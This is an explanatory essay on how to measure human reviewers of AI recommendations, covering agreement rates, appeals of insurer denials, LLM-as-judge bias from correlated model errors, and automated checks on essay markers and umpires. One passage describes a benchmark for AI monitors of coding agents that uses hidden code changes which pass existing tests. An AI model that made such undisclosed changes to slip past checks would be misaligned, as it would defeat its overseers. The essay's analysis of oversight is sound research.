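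In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 discrepant results and could not resolve 34 of them. The new test's agreement on positive results rose to 95.3%, while agreement on negative results stayed at 99.9%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took a more careful approach. Its researchers investigated the discrepancies and reported their findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

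An office does its own discrepant analysis if it counts every agreement as correct and has an investigator settle only the disagreements. In the 10,000-case example, before reviewers are scored on agreement, this would give the reviewers an accuracy of 98.2% and the model 97%. The true figures are 91.2% and 90%. Both estimates are seven percentage points too high because the reviewers and the model were both wrong in 7% of cases, which the office counted as correct.

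Checking overrides is still fairer than a plain agreement score, because a reviewer isn't marked down for catching an error. The perfect reviewer who scored 90% on agreement would get 100% if the investigator upheld all her overrides. But the rubber-stamper would also get 100%, because she never overrides the model and so the investigator has nothing to check.

Researchers can sometimes estimate accuracy well from disagreements if they also have other information. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an updated diagnostic model with an earlier version. Experts adjudicated only 307 of 4,302 episodes. From these, the researchers estimated that the updated model correctly cleared 87.5% of the episodes without the condition, close to the 88.9% they found in a separate validation. The calculation also needed other inputs, and their uncertainty widened its margin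 of error. Similarly, an office that already had a reliable estimate of its model's accuracy could find its reviewers' accuracy by adding their net gain, which it can measure from the disagreements.

### What a match is worth as evidence

An office might reply that the agreements have already had a check, because a person read each file and reached the same answer. How much that check is worth depends on how likely the person would have been to accept a wrong answer. A match multiplies the odds that the model is right by

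*a ÷ (1 − b)*

In the 10,000-case example, the odds that the model is right start at 9 to 1. For each of four kinds of reviewer, the table gives the chance that the model is right when the reviewer agrees with it. The blind reviewer decides yes-or-no cases without seeing the model's recommendation, is right 90% of the time, and makes errors independently of the model.

| Reviewer | A match multiplies the odds by | Chance the model is right after a match |
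|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 1 | 90% |
| Reviewers after scoring | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| Reviewers before scoring | 1.4 | 92.6% |
| Blind reviewer | 9 | 98.8% |

The blind reviewer is slightly less accurate than the reviewers before scoring, who are right on 91.2% of cases, but her agreement with the model is much stronger evidence that the model is right. She would seldom reach the model's wrong answer on her own, whereas the other reviewers accept it 70% of the time when they see it. Her agreement would be weaker evidence if she and the model tended to make the same errors.

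Even a diligent reviewer's agreement can lose its value if she sees the model's answer first. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who reads "refuse" at the top of the screen may look through the file for reasons to refuse and stop once she has found one. She would truthfully say she had read the file and agreed.

A catch rate as low as 30% is realistic. The students in Skitka's NASA report avoided only about 35% of the automated aid's wrong instructions, though the child-welfare workers who saw miscalculated risk scores did better than if they had accepted every score. An office can't assume its own reviewers resemble either group. It needs their catch rate to estimate how much their agreement is worth, and it can't get that rate from the disagreements.

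### Drafts that reviewers leave unchanged

The same problem arises when a model writes a draft and a person checks it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of drafts that people kept and, separately, the share of cases on which two people agreed.

The researchers were building a test for AI systems that monitor other AI systems as they write software. For one part, SilentSwap, they made 500 small changes to programs. Each change altered a program's documented behaviour without failing the existing tests. A model drafted an explanation of each change for the answer key, and human reviewers kept 486 of the 500 drafts (97.2%) without changing their meaning. Separately, two reviewers assessed the changes, the second without seeing the first one's labels or notes. They agreed on 468 (93.6%).

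If both percentages refer to the same 500 items, the reviewers disagreed about 32 of them, while the earlier check had changed only 14 drafts. That check therefore left at least 18 drafts unchanged even though two people, working separately, reached different conclusions about those items. The 97.2% retention rate measures how often the reviewers kept the model's drafts, and it would be a mistake to report it as the drafts' accuracy.

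The test has two other parts. In SpecGAP, a model matched requirements missing from a task document to the code that implemented them. In FeedbackTrace, it picked out decisions that a user should have had a chance to approve.

| Part of the test | Model's work kept after human review | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 66.5% | 92.4% |
| SilentSwap | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| FeedbackTrace | 64% to 75%, depending on the item | 93.0% |

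Agreement between reviewers hardly varies, but retention ranges from 64% to 97.2%. Some of that variation arises because the tasks define keeping a draft differently. In FeedbackTrace, people revised the wording in all 100 sessions, so a stricter definition would have put retention at zero. The SilentSwap drafts may also have been good. Before anyone reviewed them, the researchers had confirmed with a dedicated test that each change altered the program's behaviour, so the model had a clear fact to explain.

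In SpecGAP, the two reviewers worked independently of each other but from the same two sets of model-written matches, so they could have agreed by accepting the same plausible mistake. The second round of FeedbackTrace was closer to blind review because the reviewers had to identify the important decisions without seeing the reference answers.

### Appeals as an outside check

Appeals can expose errors that the model and the reviewer share. A patient who loses her place in a nursing home can appeal whether or not the reviewer agreed with the model. If the appeal succeeds, the insurer has a record of a possible mistake that its own staff never flagged.

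*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers the requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

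naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. The denial rate was 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%.

*New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the care provider association LeadingAge, takes the 97% as a measure of how often the contractors' algorithms or AI tools "get the decision wrong". The figures can't support that conclusion. For every 10,000 requests, there were 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 984 denials. Even if we treat every reversal as proof that the denial was wrong, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to more than 99%. Errors among the 8,800 approvals aren't counted either, because patients don't appeal when they get what they asked for.

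The inspectors say only that the overturn rate shows some patients were at first refused necessary care, and that it raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth has produced a similar figure, the widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. If that means 0.2% of denials, then 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. The complaint's appeal rate is far below the inspectors' 18%, possibly because the two rates cover different kinds of decision.

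An earlier federal inspection shows how misleading reversal rates can be. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts reviewed a random sample of 250 denied requests for care from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approvals. The inspectors also give two figures based on appeals:

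- Between 2014 and 2016, insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed.
- In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests for care and overturned 86,193 of those denials after an appeal, which is just under 6%.

These figures cover different years and partly different sets of decisions, so the comparison is rough. Still, reversals were far above the random sample's estimate as a share of appeals and well below it as a share of all denials. In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Dinerstein (2026) warns that reversals on appeal do not match statistical error rates, but in a footnote he puts the 13% next to an "error rate" of 80% for the algorithm.

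People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but an appeal takes time and energy while a sick person waits in hospital. According to LeadingAge, insurers took an average of six days to decide these appeals. In Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Some patients with the best cases may therefore never appeal.

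A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Connole that insurers often reverse a denial because a doctor's office has sent information missing from the original request. Yaver suggests making insurers explain each reversal, which would separate those cases from mistakes.

Insurers may also concede appeals for strategic reasons. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, explains that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case can go to an independent reviewer. Losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to give in to the people who make them. KFF's figures allow a comparison between three kinds of care:

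| Kind of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Average Medicare payment per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |

Appeals succeed less often where people file more of them, which fits the idea that people appeal their strongest cases first. They also succeed less often where care costs more, which fits the idea that insurers give in when it is cheap to do so. Three rows of data are too few to distinguish these explanations.

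Appeal success rates also vary widely between insurers. The American Hospital Association reports a range of 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. Insurers' appeal policies and the quality of their first decisions may explain part of that variation.

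None of these rates measures the model's accuracy separately. A successful appeal reverses the final decision, so it is evidence about the reviewer's accuracy. Attributing the mistake to the model would require checking what it recommended. The inspectors counted requests for admission, whereas nH Predict is best known for projecting how long patients stay. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study which found that the tool shortened stays but did not significantly change patients' chances of going to a nursing facility. If so, reversed admission denials are poor evidence about the tool, although LeadingAge says naviHealth uses an algorithm for both admission and length-of-stay decisions.

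The same study found no increase in deaths or readmissions, which is some evidence that the shorter stays did no serious harm. But patients may still have been entitled to longer stays under Medicare's rules. LeadingAge reports that the inspectors plan an in-depth review of a sample of case files. If the sample includes denials that nobody appealed, the review could show how many of those were wrong.

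### When regulators distrust a high agreement rate

An employer may take a 97% agreement rate as a sign of good work, while data protection authorities may take it as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the decisions.

*What is ADM?*, draft guidance that the UK Information Commissioner's Office updated in March 2026, explains that special legal rules apply when an organisation makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must provide safeguards, which include letting the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The rules don't apply if staff really make the decisions, so organisations have a reason to say that their staff do.

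The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers are "routinely agreeing" with the outputs and can't show that they have genuinely assessed them, their decisions may count as fully automated under the law. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice that reviewers should check recommendations and not "routinely" apply them.

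The guidance also says reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. That is hard to believe when their company marks them down for overrides. The company's high agreement rate might please the managers who set the target while weakening its claim that people make the decisions.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the regulator examined recruitment, most employers said their software only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that the software was often making them. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as fully automated.

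That manager might have a moderate overall agreement rate. If he turns down many green candidates after reading their answers carefully, those overrides will hide that he never overrides a red. An office would have to calculate his agreement separately for each colour to see this, and even then it wouldn't know whether the red candidates deserved rejection.

A high agreement rate doesn't show how many of the model's errors reviewers missed. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases, and reviewers in each office override the model 300 times, for an agreement rate of 97%. An investigator finds that all 300 overrides in each office were right.

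| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Overrides that prove right | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Model errors | 300 | 2,000 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 15% |
| Reviewer accuracy | 100% | 83% |

Office 1 has a good model and excellent reviewers. Office 2 has a poor model and reviewers who miss 1,700 of its errors. Their records of disagreements are identical, so neither an employer nor a regulator could tell the offices apart by counting matches or investigating overrides.

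The ICO's test avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on both the agreement rate and whether reviewers can show that they assessed the cases. Office 1 could pass by showing that its reviewers opened the documents, spent a plausible amount of time on them, and sometimes obtained facts the model didn't have. But reviewers at Office 2 might have done all of that too and still been persuaded by wrong recommendations, and the test doesn't measure whether a genuine review was accurate.

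A lower agreement rate wouldn't prove that review was genuine either. An office worried about the regulator could tell its reviewers to override one recommendation in ten. If the reviewers chose the cases at random and the model was right 90% of the time, nine out of ten overrides would turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

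## Checking reviewers with a second model

A second-model audit scores reviewers by how often they agree with a different model. This seems to avoid the circularity of a plain agreement score. A reviewer can gain a mark for catching an error, but only if the auditing model gets that case right, and the same limit applies to a human auditor. The audit is therefore less useful the more errors the two models share.

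### How shared errors change the ranking

In this invented example, an office handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Its own model and the auditing model each get 100 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer matches the auditing model only on the 900 cases it gets right, so she scores 90%.

A rubber-stamper's score is the rate at which the two models agree. If the models share ten errors, the average when their errors are independent, each makes 90 errors that the other doesn't. They then disagree on 180 cases, and the rubber-stamper scores 82%. If they share 60 errors, they disagree on only 80 cases, and she scores 92%, two points above the perfect reviewer.

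The table adds the caseworker from earlier examples, who accepts 95% of correct recommendations and catches 60% of wrong ones. The auditing model is assumed to be as accurate on the errors she catches as on those she misses, and as accurate on the correct recommendations she changes as on those she accepts.

| Errors the two models share | Perfect reviewer | Caseworker | Rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|---|
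| 10 | 90% | 83.2% | 82% |
| 20 | 90% | 83.9% | 84% |
| 50 | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 60 | 90% | 86.7% | 92% |
| 100 | 90% | 89.5% | 100% |
| *True accuracy* | *100%* | *91.5%* | *90%* |

The perfect reviewer scores below the rubber-stamper once the models share more than half of their errors. The caseworker does so much sooner, at about 20 shared errors, although she is more accurate than the rubber-stamper. Her lead is small because she makes 60 repairs and 45 mistakes. With 20 shared errors, her repairs gain 48 matches and lose 12, a net gain of 36, while her mistakes lose a net 37. An office whose reviewers are good but not perfect therefore needs an auditing model whose errors are close to independent of its own model's.

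At 100 shared errors, the auditing model is a copy of the office's model, and every score is a plain agreement rate again.

A more accurate auditing model helps, but a rubber-stamper can still outscore a perfect reviewer. Suppose the auditing model makes 60 errors instead of 100, and the office's model makes all 60 of them too. The perfect reviewer scores 94% and the rubber-stamper 96%. If the auditing model makes only 40 errors, the perfect reviewer scores 96% and the rubber-stamper 94%, even if the office's model makes all 40 too. But an office with a model that good should probably use it to make the recommendations, unless it is too slow or expensive to run on every case.

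### How often models make the same mistakes

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. On average, a pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, against a chance rate of 12.7%.

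The 60% is how often two models give the same answer on questions that both missed. It leaves out the questions that only one missed, so it isn't the share of errors that two models have in common and can't be used to place a typical pair past the halfway mark in the example. In a yes-or-no task, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the figure would be 100% whether they shared ten errors out of 100 or all of them.

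An office needs to know how often the auditing model repeats the errors of the office's own model. Let *c* be the share of those errors on which the auditing model is also wrong, and let *g* be the statistic that Kim and colleagues measured. The auditing model then gives the same wrong answer on a share *c·g* of the errors and the right answer on 1 − *c*. A rubber-stamper outscores a perfect reviewer when

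*c·g > 1 − c*

If *g* is 60%, this happens once *c* passes 62.5%. In a yes-or-no task, *g* is 100% and the threshold is 50%, as before. The leaderboard average gives *g* but not *c*, so it isn't enough to tell whether a typical pair of models would rank reviewers correctly.

Two models in the study, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. If an office used one of these models to audit rubber-stamped decisions from the other, it would count nearly all of those wrong answers as correct. The two models came from different companies, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that they were related. Buying the auditing model from another supplier is therefore not a reliable safeguard, although models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture,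 tended to make more similar errors.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of that similarity may come from the questions. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong option that is nearly right may attract good models in particular. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will also appear to share an error.

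The same study includes a task closer to office work, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. This figure probably overstates how alike the models' errors were. If a person gave one résumé an oddly low rating, every model that rated it sensibly would seem to have made the same error.

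Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that includes the cases only one model gets wrong. It builds on an older statistic called error consistency:

*error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)*

"Observed" is the share of cases on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share there would be if their errors were independent. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it compares whether the models are right, so it needs the correct answers. Two models that are each right on 90% of cases would by chance both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so the expected share is 82%. With ten shared errors in the invented example, the observed share is also 82%, and error consistency is 0. With 60 shared errors, the observed share is 92%, and error consistency is (0.92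 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56.

The perfect reviewer falls behind when error consistency passes 0.44. If each model made 300 errors instead of 100, she would fall behind at 0.29, so an office can't use one cut-off for every pair of models.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, modifies error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. For yes-or-no tasks with no probabilities, it gives the same result as error consistency. By this measure too, models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases.

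The models in both studies mostly date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, two current models would share a larger fraction of their errors, though each would make fewer. A benefits office also can't learn from multiple-choice tests how its own two models will err on housing applications. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and judged model.

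Estimating how often the auditing model repeats the office model's errors takes more cases than an office might expect, because only the cases with those errors are informative. If an investigator establishes the right answer for 200 randomly chosen files and the office's model is 90% accurate, she will find about 20 errors. If the auditing model repeats ten of them, the true share of repeated errors could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. With 1,000 files and 100 errors, half of them repeated, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%.

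### When one language model judges another

Both teams also tested models as judges. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as an answer key for marking the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they repeated its own errors. It underrated more accurate models, which is the ceiling Soboroff described. Models from the judge's own company often received some of the largest boosts.

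Goel and colleagues put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once with the options removed. Each of nine judging models then decided whether the free-text answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. The multiple-choice results gave a separate measure of each model's accuracy and of its similarity to the judge.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. But on the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher. The auditing model in the invented example makes the same mistake when it shares too many errors with the office's model.

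The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84 across all the judges. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another and also deserve high marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones. All nine judges were still biased, though the larger ones were less so.

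Earlier researchers found that language models favour text they wrote, a bias called self-preference. Some public leaderboards deal with this by leaving the judging model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Part of this may be shared error rather than "preference". If two models have learned the same falsehood, one will mark the other's false answer as correct however it is written. A judge may also favour familiar phrasing, which could matter in offices where reviewers edit a model's drafts. An unedited draft may closely resemble the auditing model's own output, unlike one the reviewer has rewritten. Neither team tested that situation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

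Dietz (2026) goes further in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, arguing that using one language model to judge another is circular and makes the evaluation invalid. If the two share biases, training data or architecture, a high score may mean only that the text sounds like a language model's output. She adds that the problem does not depend on how good the underlying model is.

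This is too strong as a general rule. In the invented example, the audit ranked all three reviewers correctly when the two models shared only ten errors. But Dietz is right that accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem. Improving the auditing model from 90% to 94% accuracy still left the rubber-stamper ahead when the office's model shared all 60 of its remaining errors.

Dietz argues that having a person confirm each of the judge's verdicts is a weak remedy, because people anchor on the verdict and tend to accept it. She proposes that people write the criteria and a language model only look for them in the answers. An expert reads some sample answers, notes what a good answer must contain, should contain or must avoid, and turns each point into a short question. The model then reports whether each answer covers each point and quotes the relevant passage. It may tidy the expert's wording but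 may not add criteria.

A benefits office could adapt this by listing what a sound decision needs, such as proof of income for every adult in the household. The auditing model would check whether the caseworker's written reasons mention each item. A person can verify each finding in seconds, and the caseworker wouldn't be penalized for overriding the recommendation if she documents her reasons. But the audit would measure how well she explains her decisions, and a well-documented decision can still be wrong. Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't test whether it produces better evaluations.

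### Automated checks on essay markers

Exam companies were using software to check human raters long before they had large language models. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, built an essay-scoring program named e-rater. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) explains that the program's developers gave it thousands of essays that human raters had already scored, and that it looks for patterns that occur in the better ones. The 2005 version used about ten features, including grammatical errors, spelling, vocabulary and organisation.

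In one check, a person scores an essay and the e-rater program scores it in the background. If the two scores are close, the person's score stands. If they differ too much, a second person reads the essay. The candidate's final score comes only from human raters, and a disagreement does not by itself mean the first rater was wrong.

To test the check, Bridgeman used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. For one sitting, he used the full official score, based on at least four human ratings, as the reference standard. He then compared four ways of scoring the other sitting by how often they came close to it:

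| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check required a second human reading for about 15% of essays. On the half-point measure, it produced about 70% of the improvement that comes from having two people read every essay. Second readings of a random 15% would probably have achieved much less, so e-rater's disagreements seem to have identified essays where another opinion was useful. This is evidence for checking human reviewers with a model, even one that learned from people.

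The reference standard in this test came from different essays on a different day, so it was independent of e-rater's scores, but it still depended on the habits of human raters. If raters generally score long essays too generously, e-rater may have learned the same bias, and the official scores would contain it too. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* makes the related point that anyone relying on machine scores needs evidence that the human scores behind them are valid.

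E-rater also isn't designed to judge whether an essay's claims are correct, and ETS considers it suitable for essays that raters score on the quality of the writing. A rater who marks down a fluent essay because it is nonsense may therefore disagree with e-rater for a good reason. Under the check, her disagreement leads to a second reading of the essay, whereas an agreement scorecard would lower her own score.

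In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), ETS researchers Breyer, Attali and colleagues deliberately biased e-rater to imitate what would happen if it had learned from a weaker group of candidates. The need for extra human readings rose by between 5% and 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring, probably because the biased model's scores differed from human scores more often and so more essays went to a second person. A bad model wastes money when disagreement only triggers another reading, but if ETS had graded its raters on their agreement with the biased version, the careful raters would have received lower marks.

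Comparing average human and automated scores can also help detect whether raters have become stricter or more lenient over time, one form of what ETS (2013) calls rater drift. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, found that tracking the gap between human scores and e-rater's helps keep the meaning of GRE writing scores consistent. If raters average 0.1 points above e-rater in January and 0.4 points above it in June, they have become 0.3 points more generous relative to e-rater, and any constant bias in e-rater cancels out.

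This works only if e-rater's bias is constant. Its scores could also diverge from the raters' if candidates began memorising impressive phrases that e-rater rewards but people don't. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, propose methods for monitoring both e-rater and human scores, and note that much about the performance of automated systems is still unknown.

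Automated scores are less dependable for judging an individual rater's accuracy. In *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines*, Shin, Wolfe and Wilson (2019) used data from a rater-training experiment to assess each rater twice, once against an automated engine and once against a human expert. The two assessments matched completely on which raters were severe or lenient, and 93.1% of the time on centrality, the habit of giving too many middling scores. They matched only 66.4% of the time on which raters were accurate.

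Severity is easier to detect because it is averaged over many essays, so the engine's errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Accuracy depends on how close each score is to the right one, so every error by the engine counts against a rater who scored the essay correctly. The study used a single data set, and Shin and colleagues caution that an engine's scores may not be stable enough to measure several kinds of rater error. The results suggest that a company could reasonably use an engine to find harsh raters but should be much more careful about using one to find inaccurate raters, which is the purpose of an agreement score.

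### Electronic review of umpires

In professional tennis, line judges call balls in or out. A system named Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, and its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the ball's width. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and a screen then shows the crowd where the ball landed. The officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's measurement.

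Hawk-Eye recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) could therefore use the same measurements to find officials' mistakes in 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. They reconstructed the original calls, including those that nobody challenged, and adjusted for the ball's speed and position, the score and the type of match.

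| Where the ball landed | Type of mistake | Estimated change with review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | Up 8.6 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Within 100 mm of the line, either side | Both | Down 1.1 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Without review, officials had wrongly called "in" on about a quarter of the balls that landed just outside the line, so the rise of 8.6 points is large. The small fall in the overall error rate could be due to chance. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that the tennis study found fewer overall errors on close calls, but the latest version of the tennis study doesn't firmly support that. Still, officials didn't seem to become careless knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes.

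Almog and colleagues suggest that wrongly calling a ball out is more awkward to reverse than wrongly calling it in. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is over and its winner is clear. If she calls it out and it was in, her call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Officials appear to have shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, which causes less trouble, even though review corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls.

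The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a public reversal, they were less likely to repeat the overturned call when a later decision was close, and this effect was larger after a mistaken "out" call. But tournaments didn't adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the shift associated with review was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

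The shift can make review more or less valuable, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all uncorrected mistakes are equally harmful and reversals do no harm, Almog and colleagues calculate that organisers could justify spending about 32% more on review than if they had ignored the change in officials' behaviour. If an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as harmful as an "out" mistake, ignoring the change overstates the value of review. An office that audits its reviewers against verified facts should likewise watch for changes in the kind of mistake they make, since the total may barely change.

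The measurement and the rule are easier to tell apart in baseball. Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. Cameras track the ball, and the system's ruling is final. The traditional rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone that depends on how the batter stands, while the automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its bottom and top edges at 27% and 53.5% of the batter's height.

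Lee and colleagues studied more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, the boundary that umpires used in practice moved towards the automated zone more than the earlier trend would predict, while their consistency in applying it mostly followed its existing trend. Umpires seem mainly to have adopted the system's definition of a strike, so an agreement score would have risen without any clear sign that they had become better at judging where the ball went.

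That may be what the league wants, since it is entitled to choose its own rules and an umpire's job is to apply them. The cameras can measure where the ball went, but they can't determine what shape the strike zone should be.

Players challenged 8,447 calls in the first 1,974 games of the season, and the system overturned 53.6% of them. Like the reversal rate for insurance appeals, this rate covers only contested decisions, and players left many mistaken calls unchallenged.

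### Language models that audit people

Hawk-Eye is a much stronger check than e-rater, for reasons that an office can look for in any auditing model:

| | e-rater | Hawk-Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | The same essay the rater read | Camera measurements the official hasn't seen |
| Source of its answers | Patterns in earlier raters' scores | A reconstruction of the ball's path |
| How people can test it | Against more human scores | Against where a ball landed |

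Recent proposals for language-model audits mostly resemble e-rater. In drug trials for depression, trained interviewers rate patients' symptoms, and companies often check those ratings by having a second person rate a recording of the interview. *From Clinician Training to Scale-Specific Conventions*, a conference abstract by DeBonis, describes using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as the second rater. The developers gave the model a rating guide, expert advice and training methods similar to those for human raters, then had it score transcripts of 50 interviews.

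The model and the interviewers gave the same score on 70% of items on average, and 91% of their ratings were within one point. When they differed, the model gave the higher score 66% of the time. It may have detected symptoms that the interviewers missed, or it may tend to score too high. The abstract reports no independent measure of how depressed the patients were, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The model also worked from transcripts, while the interviewers heard the patients speak.

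EMA Wellness, the company developing the system, uses agreement between the model and interviewers to judge how well the model is doing, and proposes to use departures from the model to find interviewers who need more training. A disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the interviewer needs correcting. The highest agreement, 98%, was on suicidal thoughts, but that may be weak evidence that either rater is accurate. According to the abstract, many items have very low average scores, so much of the agreement on them could be chance. Three of the abstract's authors work for EMA Wellness.

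Exam boards are considering similar checks. Tes (2024), an education magazine, reported that AQA, England's largest exam board, planned a trial to compare AI marks with those of senior examiners. AQA said it hoped to use the process to identify and correct unusual marking by individuals. Senior examiners are a better reference standard than the model's own output, though they may still share mistakes with the examiners they supervise. Ofqual (2026), England's exam regulator, sees promise in using AI to check the quality of human marking, but warns that such systems can repeat or amplify biases in their training data. According to its working paper on the subject, Ofqual doesn't allow AI alone to decide a student's mark.

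The GRE results suggest that a language model can still help audit reviewers by picking out cases for a second person to read, even if it learned from human judgements and sees nothing the reviewer didn't. For this, it only has to disagree with a reviewer more often when she is wrong, and it doesn't have to be right when it disagrees. Scoring her on the disagreements requires much more of the model, because each of its errors then counts for or against her.

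An office that scores reviewers this way could reduce shared errors by giving the auditing model information that the office's own model lacks, such as payroll records that show whether an applicant's stated income is correct. If both models read only the application form, neither can detect a false statement that the form doesn't contradict, however different their designs are.

The office can also choose the auditing model's training data. Investigators' findings about who really qualified would be a good source, if the office has enough of them. It will probably have many more of its reviewers' past decisions, but those are a poor substitute. Where reviewers accepted the office model's mistakes, the auditing model will learn to treat those mistakes as correct and will give lower scores to reviewers who catch them.

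## Reviewed decisions as training labels

An office's own model can inherit its predecessor's mistakes in the same way. The office has to retrain its model from time to time because applicants and rules change, and the reviewers' past decisions are usually the cheapest source of training labels. If the reviewers mostly accepted the old model's recommendations, the new model is trained mostly on the old model's output. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), who study medical models, warn that updates can also introduce new risks.

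Suppose a self-employed woman whose income varies from month to month applies for housing support. She qualifies, but the office's model treats her best month as typical. The mistake can then go round in a loop:

1. The model recommends refusing her.
2. The caseworker accepts the recommendation.
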